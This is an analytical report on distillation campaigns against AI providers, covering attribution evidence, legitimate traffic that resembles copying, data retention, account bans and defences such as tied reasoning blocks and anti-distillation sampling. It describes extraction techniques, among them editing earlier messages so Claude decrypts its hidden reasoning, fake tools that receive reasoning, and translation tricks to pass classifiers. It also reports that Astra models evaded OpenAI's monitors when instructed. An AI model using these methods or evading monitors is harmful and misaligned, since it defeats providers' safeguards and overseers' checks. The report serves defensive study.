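The seniority of the staff also supports the view that the organisation directed the campaign, because senior people can assign work to others and approve spending, which would have come to $170,000 at five cents per exchange. But a public profile is the easiest thing for an impostor to copy, and senior staff are the obvious people to impersonate. Anthropic mentions only the metadata as its basis for this attribution, although the IP addresses and infrastructure it lists for the three campaigns together may have contributed.

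The MiniMax campaign was the largest of the three, with over 13 million exchanges. It targeted agentic coding, tool use and the orchestration of several tools or agents. Anthropic attributed it to MiniMax using request metadata and infrastructure indicators, and checked the timing against the company's public product roadmap. Anthropic linked the accounts to the company but mentioned no individual staff.

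Infrastructure could be the best evidence in all three cases that the company directed the campaign, or it could be nearly worthless, depending on who else had access to it. If the requests attributed to MiniMax, for example, came from servers that it rents and uses for its own products, an outsider would have needed access to those servers to send them. If they came from a relay that MiniMax also used, the relay's other customers could just as easily have sent them. Anthropic did not say which kind of infrastructure it found.

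A match with a product roadmap helps explain why a company would want the data at that time, but coincidences are common. If a developer releases a model every two months and an investigator accepts any campaign that ends within two weeks before a release, an unrelated campaign has an almost one in four chance of matching. Anthropic's timing evidence is better because it found the campaign before MiniMax released the model, so it did not have to search past releases for a match.

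The campaign probably cost about $650,000, at five cents an exchange, so it is implausible that an employee acted alone. However, stolen accounts or a reseller's discount could have reduced the cost considerably.

Corroboration from other companies could strengthen any of these attributions. Anthropic said that industry partners had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms "in some cases", but it named neither the partners nor the cases. This evidence is stronger if the partners reached their conclusions independently, and Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies. If a partner searched its logs for an address from Anthropic and found it, that would show that the same operator used both services, but it would add no evidence that the operator worked for DeepSeek. A partner that had already traced the address to DeepSeek from its own records would add such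 evidence.

The law and policy journal Just Security treats OpenAI's disclosure to Congress about DeepSeek employees as corroboration of the pattern Anthropic described. The disclosure makes Anthropic's claim about DeepSeek's researchers more plausible, because a second company says that people from the same laboratory did something similar. It gives less support to the claims about Moonshot and MiniMax, and it doesn't show that the accounts in Anthropic's cluster belonged to the employees OpenAI referred to.

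### OpenAI's campaign of July 2026

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a campaign in which operators had manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning in readable form. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Reasoning Extraction Campaign Linked to Moonshot AI Associates* (2026) reports that the activity began at a low volume on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, and that OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the campaign on 28 July.

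OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users during the peak, but these were attempts, so they do not show how much reasoning the operators obtained. It eventually found more than 15,000 users who had sent similar prompts. That similarity is not enough to prove coordination, and OpenAI said it did not know whether all the activity was related. It attributed only a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot AI. Press coverage of OpenAI's post does not give the size of this cluster, so it does not show what share of the users OpenAI attributed to them.

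"Associated with" is also vague, since it could apply to a Moonshot researcher, a contractor, a former employee or a supplier of training data. Johnson's article uses the phrase below its headline, but its text refers to individuals working "on behalf of" Moonshot, which implies that the company had asked for the work. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, presents Moonshot itself as the accused, and its summary describes the company as using distillation on a wide scale. These differing accounts of the same disclosure appeared within a day.

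OpenAI's post gave no technical evidence for the attribution, as Johnson and The Hacker News noted. When Johnson's publication, CyberScoop, asked for more, OpenAI declined "for security reasons". This is reasonable, since operators who learned that a label in their requests had identified them would remove it. But without the evidence, readers can't compare the rival explanations and have to rely on OpenAI's judgement and record.

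Anthropic reported earlier in September that Moonshot had used a similar method to recover Claude's hidden reasoning, which makes Moonshot a plausible suspect. But Anthropic said the same of DeepSeek, so the method doesn't distinguish between the two laboratories. Others could have used it too. In August, researchers from MATS Research, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and a security firm published a study of a similar weakness in Claude, Gemini and GPT, according to The Hacker News, and they must have made at least some test requests first. A few researchers would not need thousands of accounts, but their work is one reason to take seriously OpenAI's doubt about whether everyone in the larger group belonged to the same campaign.

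A shared reseller might explain the difference between the core cluster and the rest. If people at Moonshot sent their requests through a reseller, the reseller's staff or other customers could have noticed the technique and tried it. Moonshot could also have run all 15,000 accounts but revealed its identity by mistake on only some of them. OpenAI's narrower attribution is consistent with both explanations.

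### The seven laboratories in Anthropic's September report

In September 2026, Anthropic attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories, again with high confidence, and gave each a tracked group name. The last column of the table lists the evidence most closely connected to each company.

| Tracked name | Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Evidence closest to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
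| GTG-16005 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Claude helped to build its internal model-development systems |
| GTG-16002 | Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Claude received its customers' requests |
| GTG-16001 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Claude received its customers' requests |
| GTG-16006 | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Employees gave their reason for changing models |
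| GTG-16008 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | The requests contained its customers' saved sessions |
| GTG-16012 | SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Claude launched and monitored its training runs |
| GTG-16003 | MiniMax | Not given | Not given | It set up a proxy service through a shell company |

Anthropic lists the last two names together, so the table assumes they are in the same order as the companies. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax would then be numbered 16001, 16002 and 16003, which matches the order in which Anthropic presented them in February.

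These cases generally provide better evidence that a company directed the campaign than the February cases do, because the work described would be difficult to do without the company's own systems. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to develop infrastructure for building models, create reinforcement learning environments and study new model architectures. Such requests normally contain source code, file names and error messages from the company's systems. An unrelated customer of a reseller would not have this material, and an impostor would have to go to great lengths to invent it.

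Anthropic also said that Alibaba had used the harvested reasoning to help train its Qwen models, including versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. This training would have taken place on Alibaba's computers, and Anthropic did not explain how it knew about it. Alibaba's engineers could have revealed it in their prompts, for example by asking Claude to fix the program that prepared the training data. Otherwise, Anthropic would have had to infer it from the form of the data and the dates of the releases.

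For Moonshot and DeepSeek, the forwarded customer requests are important evidence that the companies directed the campaigns. An employee acting alone might copy a model unnoticed, but would find it harder to replace the answers that paying customers receive. The size of DeepSeek's campaign also makes a small unofficial project much less plausible than it was in February. At the same assumed five cents each, its 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks would have cost about $600,000.

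Anthropic says that Moonshot itself forwarded the requests to Claude, but it did not discuss the possibility that another company did. Anyone can download Kimi's weights and offer the model as a service, and many of the forwarded exchanges came from users of third-party routing services, which pass requests to whichever company hosts the chosen model. A dishonest host could advertise Kimi, send the requests to Claude through stolen accounts and sell the saved answers. Anthropic may have ruled out other hosts, perhaps because some customers used Moonshot's own app, but it did not publish the evidence.

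The Zhipu case has unusually direct evidence of the operators' intentions. Anthropic said that Zhipu employees gave up on its newer Fable model because its safeguards had degraded their attack, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's model "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". Anthropic must have seen the employees explain this choice, most probably in instructions to Claude. Their explanation would be good evidence that they knew what they were doing, but would not by itself show who had told them to do it. However, the campaign took place shortly before the release of Zhipu's GLM 5.3, which fits a company project. Anthropic was more careful about Zhipu's wider use of Claude to judge answers, filter training data and write tasks, saying only that Zhipu "likely" used the results throughout its training pipeline.

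Xiaomi's saved customer sessions could have come only from someone with access to them. That could be the company, an employee who had taken a copy, or one of the routing services that many of the customers used, since these may keep their own records. Anthropic stated as fact that Xiaomi ran a campaign, but said only that Xiaomi "may" have offered its free trial in order to collect conversations. The evidence for this motive is mostly the timing, and Xiaomi might instead have thought of using the conversations after the trial proved popular.

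SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, so it may not have directed anyone to collect them. The evidence against it concerns the training. Anthropic said that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and then launch and monitor the training runs. This evidence is much more direct than in most cases, where the provider sees the answers leave its service and has to guess what the recipient did with them.

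It is harder to judge whether MiniMax owned the proxy service. Anthropic said that the shell company behind the service had no obvious links to MiniMax and did not disclose the relationship. The service sold only American models, but that doesn't indicate who owned it. Company registrations, payment records or evidence of shared staff could establish ownership. Anthropic published none of these, so readers have to take the connection to MiniMax on trust.

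## Telling competitors from researchers and heavy customers

After tracing a campaign, investigators still have to judge what kind of operator is behind it. Google Threat Intelligence Group attributes the copying attempts it saw in 2025 to private companies and researchers around the world, and none to the state hacking groups it tracks. It does not say how it sorted the operators or how many fell into each category. A company that takes 100,000 answers to build a commercial model does Google more harm than a student who takes them for a thesis, but their traffic may look the same, and it may also look like that of a customer who has no interest in training a model.

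### Companies, researchers and state groups

Google can reasonably call an operator a company if a business pays for the accounts or rents the servers that send the requests. A university email address or a campus network suggests a researcher. The best evidence is a later publication in which the operators name themselves and explain what they did with the answers. Companies seldom write publicly about their own copying, so researchers are probably easier to identify and may be overrepresented among the operators Google has identified.

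Google can check for state hacking groups by comparing the accounts with servers and habits it knows from years of tracking hackers. A state laboratory with no history of hacking would not match any of them, nor would a private company that copies a model with its government's knowledge, as US agencies say Chinese companies probably did.

Some operators fit two categories. A company may pay for a university group's API access and receive the data in return. A start-up founder may still use an old university address, which shows only that the university once gave them an account. Researchers may also publish a dataset of the model's answers, which a competitor can then train on without sending the provider any prompts.

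### The s1 project

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to train a model that reasons at length. They worked at Stanford, the University of Washington, Ai2 and the company Contextual AI. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, sent each to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking through its API, and saved the reasoning trace and answer. They then reduced the collection in steps.

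| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Collect questions and traces | 59,029 |
| Remove questions that caused API errors | 54,116 |
| Remove badly formatted questions | 51,581 |
| Remove questions that either of two Qwen models could solve | 24,496 |
| Choose hard questions from 50 fields | 1,000 |

The final thousand include 384 questions from sources the researchers trusted enough to exempt from the later filters. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the thousand traces took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American school mathematics competition. Afterward it solved 15, and 17 when the researchers extended its reasoning, compared with 18 for Gemini.

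Training on all 59,000 traces raised the score only from 15 to 16, while training on a random thousand gave 11. The choice of questions mattered much more than their number. A copier who tested the questions on the Qwen models first could have sent Gemini fewer than half as many, so the number of queries is a poor guide to how much a copier gains.

To an investigator at Google, this traffic would have looked much like a commercial campaign. The model the researchers queried launched in December 2024, according to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), and the s1 paper appeared the following month. The researchers must therefore have averaged about 1,000 questions a day or more. Their total was more than half that of the 100,000-prompt campaign Google later described. The questions were self-contained problems, over half of them from one mathematics collection, and an ordinary user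 would not work through decades of old competition papers in a few weeks.

Anthropic would have seen a different part of the project. The researchers, an American academic group, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade the two Qwen models' attempts at each question and find out which questions were too easy. This would come to about 100,000 grading requests. Alibaba makes Qwen, so an investigator who recognised the style of the answers might have wrongly suspected Alibaba of using Claude to improve its own models.

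Tricking a model into revealing its reasoning is a common sign of copying, but Gizmodo noted that the researchers had no need to do this because Google's model showed the thinking behind each answer. Google now usually shows only a summary. A group repeating the project with a current Gemini model would have to use the summaries or try to extract the full reasoning, and trying to extract it would make the group look like an attacker.

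Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), in force from 13 December 2024, prohibited using the service "to develop models that compete with the Services" and attempting to "extract or replicate any component of the Services". The s1 researchers could argue that a free research model does not compete with a paid service, but anyone can download s1-32B and use it for some of the same work. The second prohibition does not depend on competition, although it is debatable whether a way of reasoning is a "component". Windows Central, citing The Verge, mentioned the terms when it covered s1. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March, contain the same two prohibitions and no exception for research.

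The project also shows how hard it is to tell researchers from competitors. The researchers published their model, code and data, so any of Google's competitors could use the thousand traces. They later made an improved version, s1.1, with traces from DeepSeek's r1, whose weights can be downloaded.

### Innocent uses that resemble copying

**Benchmarking.** A company that compares models before buying one sends each the same test questions. It may use several accounts because each has a rate limit or because several employees share the work. These tests could set off Khilar's detector as often as copying did.

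The number of distinct questions can help separate testing a model from collecting training data. Muennighoff and colleagues tested s1 on 728 questions from three benchmarks, about an eightieth of the number they collected for training. But testers often ask each question many times to average out chance. With 64 attempts each, the 728 questions would produce 46,592 requests, so an investigator should count distinct questions as well as requests.

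**Bulk document processing.** An insurer might send 50,000 claims with the same instructions and ask for the date, the amount and the type of damage. This traffic has a high volume, a fixed template and no follow-up questions, like a training set. It differs in the ratio of output to input:

r = words in the answers / words in the prompts

The ratio of response length to prompt length, r, is 0.01 for a 2,000-word claim with a 20-word answer and 50 for a 60-word mathematics problem with a 3,000-word trace. A provider can calculate r without reading any text, and Google's terms list the length of each prompt and response among the usage data it collects. But a low ratio does not rule out copying, because a copier who uses the model for grading also sends long prompts and receives short answers.

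**Synthetic test data.** Software companies need invented patient records, invoices or customer complaints to test their products without exposing real ones. They may ask for thousands of varied examples, as someone copying a model would. But their requests usually specify the fields and formats of a particular program, and they have little reason to ask for the model's reasoning. Some customers also train on the examples, perhaps to build a small model that sorts complaints by subject. Such a model poses little competition to Gemini, but the provider can't easily tell its training data from a rival's.

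**Safety evaluation.** Researchers who test a model's defences send prompts that break the rules, often in thousands of variations. Some try to extract hidden reasoning to find out whether copiers could. A copier has a strong reason to keep a working technique secret, while researchers normally report what they find to the provider, though the report may arrive months after the traffic.

### Identity, purpose and later use

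A customer's verified identity is evidence of what its account is being used for, but not proof. An insurance company is unlikely to be building a rival to Claude, but someone else may be using its stolen API key. An AI developer may well be building a rival and still have a legitimate reason to test Claude, such as publishing a comparison with its own model.

Investigators can also ask customers what they are doing. According to Google's *Additional usage policies*, Google may email a Gemini API customer to understand the use case before it limits, suspends or closes the account. A customer can lie, but investigators can check the answer against the customer's traffic. If a company says that it processes invoices, its prompts should contain invoices. If it says that it is running a benchmark, the traffic should stop once the benchmark is complete and perhaps resume when a new model is released.

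The most direct evidence is how the customer later uses the answers, but the provider usually can't see that. In January 2025, Google could have seen from its logs that someone was collecting answers to mathematics problems, but not whether that person would calculate a score and delete the answers or train a model on them. Muennighoff and colleagues answered that question by publishing their work. If a company doesn't disclose how it uses the answers, investigators have to infer its intentions from its prompts, which gives them a reason to read more of its traffic.

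### The privacy cost of reading prompts

Prompts may contain medical records, unpublished research or a company's source code. Business customers therefore want providers to delete their text quickly, while investigators want to keep it long enough to recognise a slow campaign. Retention rules now differ by service and by model.

| Service | Text that the provider keeps | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Prompts and answers | 55 days |
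| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts under investigation for suspicious activity | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and Mythos | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, Mythos-class models | Prompts and answers | At least 30 days |
| Anthropic, conversations flagged as violations | Prompts and answers | Up to 2 years |

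Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) introduced the 30-day retention rule for its strongest models on 9 June, on every platform that offers them. Customers can no longer get zero data retention where those models are available, although eligible customers using earlier models still can. Under zero data retention, the company does not store prompts or responses after returning the answer (Anthropic, *API and data retention*), so an investigator who becomes suspicious a week later has no text to examine.

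Even 30 days of retention can be too short. If a copier tests extraction techniques in May and collects answers in July, Anthropic may have deleted the May trial by the time an investigator discovers the collection in late July. Anthropic can keep text longer once a safety investigation has begun, but someone has to notice the campaign first. It keeps its safety classifiers' scores for flagged conversations for up to seven years, long after it deletes the text.

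Short retention also makes detectors harder to calibrate. Khilar's detector sets its thresholds from the preceding eight weeks and compares each of those weeks with the four before it, so it needs about twelve weeks of history. A provider that deletes text after 30 or 55 days would have to keep numerical summaries of the prompts instead. These summaries reveal less than the text, but they still describe what customers asked about.

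By default, Google exempts Cloud customers from prompt logging for most of its models if they have a master agreement, as large organisations typically do. Google therefore sees a smaller share of the text from some of its heaviest users than from other customers, although it knows who they are. In August 2026, Google also let other customers apply for an exemption, but by November its policy for its own models no longer offered this option.

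Google's stated reasons for keeping text may also limit a search for copying. Its terms for the paid Gemini API let it log prompts only to detect and prevent violations of its Prohibited Use Policy and to meet legal obligations. The ban on building competing models is in a separate document, the additional terms, so it is unclear whether Google may search those logs for copying alone. For Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), however, Google may check compliance with the customer's whole agreement. It does part of this checking with "anonymized shingles", which are presumably short runs of words, like those that reveal a shared template, that let software match prompts without showing them to a person.

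### Summaries instead of conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read every conversation. A model first writes a short summary of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers and groups similar ones with a method called k-means, which looks for the groups that make this sum as small as possible:

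Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers for conversation i, and μ_c(i) is the average of the group that contains it. A model then gives each group a title and description for analysts to browse. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model omits private details from the summary of each conversation and again from the description of each group. Clio also discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any descriptions that still contain private information. For this check, a model grades each description from 1 to 5, where 1 means it contains direct identifiers such as names (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026). *CLIOPATRA* studies how an attacker could extract private information from Clio's output despite these measures.

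When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it removes two of the tool's four privacy layers by keeping small groups of conversations and skipping the final check. It can also link the results to individual accounts, because it has to identify accounts to ban them. Privacy then depends largely on limiting which employees see the results. A few authorised reviewers may also read the original conversations in a suspicious group.

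Clio has revealed coordinated use that was not visible in single conversations. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search keywords on the same topic, though no individual conversation broke the rules. In another, investigators followed up unusual traffic from several accounts and found that their owners were reselling access to Claude. Because Clio groups requests by meaning, rewording a template may not hide the coordination.

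For detecting copying, Clio is more useful for finding groups of similar conversations than for explaining them. It would probably have grouped the s1 questions with thousands of students' homework. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot establish what a user intends, and say that Anthropic did not automatically ban accounts based only on its groups. They also used Clio to find mistakes in Anthropic's other classifiers, which had flagged job application advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful.

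### Appeals by banned customers

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures cover every kind of violation, and Anthropic does not report copying separately.

About 11% of appeals succeeded, overturning 0.4% of all bans. The share of wrongful bans could be higher than 0.4%, because some innocent people give up or never learn that they can appeal. It is probably well below 11%, because innocent people are more likely to appeal than people who opened large numbers of fake accounts.

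An accusation of copying is particularly hard to disprove. A customer can show the provider a product, a contract or the program that sent the requests, but can't prove they never trained a model on the answers. The travel company that complained on OpenAI's forum was in this position. If the provider emails before banning the account, as Google's policy allows, the customer can explain while their product is still working.

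### Researcher access and safe harbour

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking for permission. Several AI companies run access programmes for them, but *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found these a poor substitute for independent access. Applicants without contacts at the company might get no reply, and a company could favour researchers who shared its views. Companies had also suspended researchers without warning or a chance to appeal. Some researchers therefore chose less sensitive subjects or shared their findings only with close colleagues.

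Their proposal has two parts. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from legal action by the company if they followed its rules for reporting vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. To stop others from abusing this protection, a company could let trusted universities or non-profit organisations decide who qualifies, or it could offer suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

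Having universities approve researchers would reduce favouritism, but a university would not see every prompt. A researcher could lose an API key or use the account for a start-up, and fraudsters already exploit research programmes. A safe harbour would therefore work best if it protected a described project for a limited time. Investigators could then compare the account's traffic with the description.

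The proposal would cover someone who tests whether a model reveals its hidden reasoning and reports the weakness. It probably would not cover s1, because Longpre and colleagues define good-faith research as testing a system for flaws or unwanted behaviour, and the s1 researchers used Gemini's answers to build another model. Protecting that kind of work would require a separate exception to the ban on distillation, and providers would have to decide whether researchers could publish the traces. Other scientists would need the traces to check the work properly, but publishing them would give the data to every competitor.

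## What companies do once they find a campaign

A company that finds a campaign has to choose between banning the accounts at once and watching them first. A ban stops the accounts from collecting more of the model's answers, but the operators will know they were detected. Watching the accounts gives the company evidence about who the operators are and what they want, but lets them keep collecting answers in the meantime.

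### Banning at once or watching first

Operators can learn from a ban by comparing the accounts they lost with those that survived. If a provider bans 60 of 100 accounts and all 60 used one relay, the operators will replace the relay. They learn much less if the provider waits two weeks and bans all 100 on the same day. Waiting can therefore protect a detection method as well as yield evidence.

Watching a campaign while it is still running can provide valuable evidence. Anthropic followed the MiniMax campaign from data generation to model launch, including MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model. It doesn't say whether it delayed any bans to gather this evidence.

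The harm from letting a campaign continue in order to watch it depends on the campaign's size. Alibaba's traffic averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day between May and July, so a week of watching would have let it collect another 11 million. A small campaign can also do much of its damage quickly. In the s1 paper, a thousand well-chosen traces produced nearly all of the student model's improvement.

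OpenAI may have faced this choice in July. Johnson writes that OpenAI first spotted the activity on 1 July, so its investigators may have watched it grow for more than three weeks before stopping it. But OpenAI refers only to the "earliest observed activity", which the investigators may have found later in old logs.

Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack, according to 许 (2026), *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Two hours of traffic from one account will rarely show who is behind it. To gather more evidence, a provider could ban most accounts in a cluster and leave a few running under tight limits, though careful operators might wonder why those few were not banned.

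### Bans, new accounts and identity checks

Resellers plan for bans. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) found that CloseAI, a Chinese reseller that claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. Copiers also use software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI.

Fast bans can make copying expensive because they spread the cost of setting up each account over fewer exchanges. Suppose a new account costs $5 to set up and makes 128 exchanges a day. Setup adds less than half a cent to each exchange if the account lasts nine days (1,152 exchanges), but about 47 cents if it lasts two hours (about 11 exchanges). Operators can respond by running every new account as fast as possible from the start, so a provider also needs low rate limits for new accounts.

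许 reports that Anthropic also sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and that since 24 September it has again charged for requests its safeguards block, provided that the safeguard has a false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to single requests, a customer who sends 100,000 legitimate requests could pay for up to 100 that were wrongly blocked. The charge also does little to deter someone using a stolen API key, because the key's owner gets the bill.

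Enforcement costs the provider revenue, since copiers usually pay for access. Anthropic said it had given up "meaningful" revenue by refusing trillions of tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) of traffic from copiers. It acknowledged that a company that did nothing would have an easier time.

A provider can also go to court. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that extraction may lead to takedowns and legal action. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a reseller over a different kind of misuse. The service sold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, which people used to make sexual deepfakes. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. CNAS uses the case to show how hard it is to enforce the law against resellers, who often work from countries with uneven enforcement and can reopen under another company name.

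Companies use stricter identity checks to try to stop the replacement accounts. Anthropic tightened its checks for students, security researchers and start-ups, and Johnson reports that OpenAI improved its sign-up controls after the July campaign. These checks inconvenience honest applicants most. A student may have no company documents and a new start-up has no trading history, while a reseller can buy documents in bulk. Sign-up checks also don't help when someone steals or borrows an account's key afterwards.

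Providers may also treat new accounts with more suspicion than old ones. Anthropic did this when it restricted access to Claude's reasoning, because it saw the most abuse from new accounts. This probably makes older accounts more valuable to resellers and thieves.

### Hiding the reasoning

Claude's API returns the hidden reasoning in an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer's software sends back with each new message. According to Anthropic's developer help page *Preserved thinking*, operators found they could get Claude to decrypt the block and print its contents by editing earlier messages in the conversation.

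The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything differs, the request fails, unless the developer has set the API to remove the block and let Claude answer without it. The check covers every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, but on four slightly older models it covers only those created since 31 August 2026.

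Honest developers also edit old messages. Their software may shorten a long conversation to save money, insert a reminder or change the list of tools halfway through a task. Anthropic offers other ways to do this, but developers have to rewrite their programs to use them. Removing the blocks is easier, but it can make Claude generate much more text, which the customer pays for.

On some models, only the account that received a thinking block, or an account linked to it, can use it. Anthropic points out that this stops operators from moving the blocks they have collected to new accounts after a ban. Banned operators therefore also lose any reasoning they have collected but not yet decrypted.

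A two-stage classifier looks for attempts that get past these rules. According to 许, it has blocked requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or write it between particular markers. Its false positive rate is below 0.1%. Anthropic has not published a comparable rate for its account bans, which harm an innocent customer more than one blocked request does.

Anthropic also measured how much the hidden reasoning helps a copier. A student model trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The second score suggests that a copier can still get a good programming model from summaries, but without the student's score before training, we can't tell how much of the full traces' benefit the summaries preserved.

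Anthropic reported in October that the data harvested by distillers had fallen by 90 to 99%. That figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. Anthropic calls the result early evidence. It can only count the data it sees distillers take, so the count would also fall if some of them had moved to accounts that Anthropic hasn't recognised.

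On 20 November 2026, OpenAI published results from internal tests of attempts to extract its models' protected reasoning. On average, the attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report.

O'Shei describes two of the changes. OpenAI now scans the text a model writes as input for a tool, such as a search engine, before sending it to the customer's software, because a copier could invent a "tool" whose input is the model's reasoning. OpenAI also ties the reasoning to the preceding messages, as Anthropic does. If someone edits an earlier message, the API drops the reasoning that followed.

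The two rates would give about 8,600 and 32 successes if applied to the 16,000 prompts that OpenAI counted at the July peak. But a low average doesn't rule out one very good technique. If OpenAI tested 500 techniques equally often, and one always worked while the other 499 always failed, the average would also be 0.2%, and a copier who found the working technique would use nothing else. The laboratory that sent Claude over 12,000 trial requests was searching for such a technique. The success rate of the best technique would therefore be more informative than the average.

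O'Shei objects that hiding the reasoning also deprives customers of tokens they pay for and need to supervise agents, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. For example, an agent clearing disk space might write that a backup folder looks unused and can be deleted. Someone who read this could stop the agent before it deleted the folder, but a summary might mention only that the agent was looking for large files.

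OpenAI's own practice supports the objection. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company describes written reasoning as potentially a richer signal for monitoring than actions and final outputs alone. The safety overview for GPT-6 Astra calls the ability to monitor reasoning a core goal of OpenAI's research programme. OpenAI therefore keeps a way to check its models that its customers can't use.

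The check isn't fully reliable, since the overview also found that Astra models could evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told them to. Customers who can't see the reasoning can still record every action, limit an agent's permissions and require approval before it deletes anything, but approving every step removes much of the benefit of having an agent. A provider could instead monitor the reasoning for the customer and send a warning. This would keep the reasoning hidden, but the customer would have to rely on the provider's judgement.

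### Altering the answers

Defences can also make the answers that copiers still receive less useful for training. Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions real-time defences that "can degrade student model performance", but does not explain how they work or whether they change what customers see.

Diao and colleagues review several such published methods. Some change the probabilities with which the model picks its words, so that a student model trained on the text makes more mistakes. Others alter answers only when an account's queries look suspicious. A watermark is a faint statistical pattern in the text that leaves traces in a student model trained on that text. It doesn't prevent copying, but the provider can later test a rival's model for those traces.

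If a company alters its answers to flagged accounts, some of the altered answers will reach innocent customers, who may outnumber the copiers. These customers would notice if they lost their accounts and could appeal, but they will probably use a slightly worse calculation without knowing it was altered.

Copiers are more likely than legitimate users to notice that a provider has secretly degraded its answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI, which themselves advise providers to alter responses, say that Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they collect for signs of countermeasures. If a defence lowers a model's accuracy on some questions from 90% to 80%, a test of about 100 questions with known answers will reveal the change nine times out of ten. An engineer who asks Gemini about a new design has no known answer to check the response against. Secret degradation may therefore do the most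 harm to legitimate users, and a provider that uses it should at least limit it to clusters with strong evidence of copying and avoid making answers less accurate.

### Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling

Diao and colleagues proposed a way around this problem in May 2026. Their method, Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS), gives every customer genuine answers but makes different accounts' answers less independent of each other.

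A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and letting a random number decide. If "therefore" has a probability of 0.6 and "so" has 0.4, a random number below 0.6 selects "therefore". Providers normally draw new random numbers for every request. LADS leaves the probabilities alone and changes only where the random numbers come from:

1. The provider sorts the question q into one of many groups with similar meanings, called buckets. The bucket's number is i = h(q).
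2. It adds one to a[i], the number of questions that this account has asked in that bucket.
3. It calculates a seed, s = SG(i, a[i]). A seed is a number from which a program can generate a long sequence that looks random. No two combinations of bucket and count share a seed.
4. It generates the random numbers from the seed and a secret key, and the model uses them to write its answer.

If two accounts each ask their third question about quadratic equations, both get the same seed, so identical questions get identical answers. Each account's next question on the subject gets a new seed because its count has risen to four.

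A person with one account never receives the same seed twice, and each possible answer is as likely as before. Similarly, if two casinos secretly used the same recording of fair dice rolls, a gambler who visited only one of them would still be playing an ordinary game.

Someone who pools the answers from many accounts is worse off. In the simplest case, a model generates pictures without any prompt, and every account's first picture is the same, as is every second picture. A copier with K accounts and T pictures from each has only T different pictures, so the quantity that training reduces becomes

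L(θ) = (1/KT) · Σₖ Σₜ ℓ(θ; xₜₖ) = (1/T) · Σₜ ℓ(θ; xₜ)

The gap between the student's error on the collected data and its error on new data then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With 50 accounts (K = 50), the gap is about seven times as large as it would otherwise be, since √50 ≈ 7.

The effect weakens when customers ask different questions. Diao and colleagues prove a bound for a copier whose questions fall into N buckets. The bound is the sum of a term proportional to 1/√(NT) and an error that depends on how much the questions within a bucket differ. LADS therefore works best against a copier who uses many accounts to collect answers on a few subjects.

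In a test of this, a large Qwen model answered mathematics and programming questions, each worded ten ways, and smaller models were then trained on the answers. Questions in the same bucket shared a seed only 70% of the time, to imitate imperfect sorting. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary sampling | LADS | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 36% |
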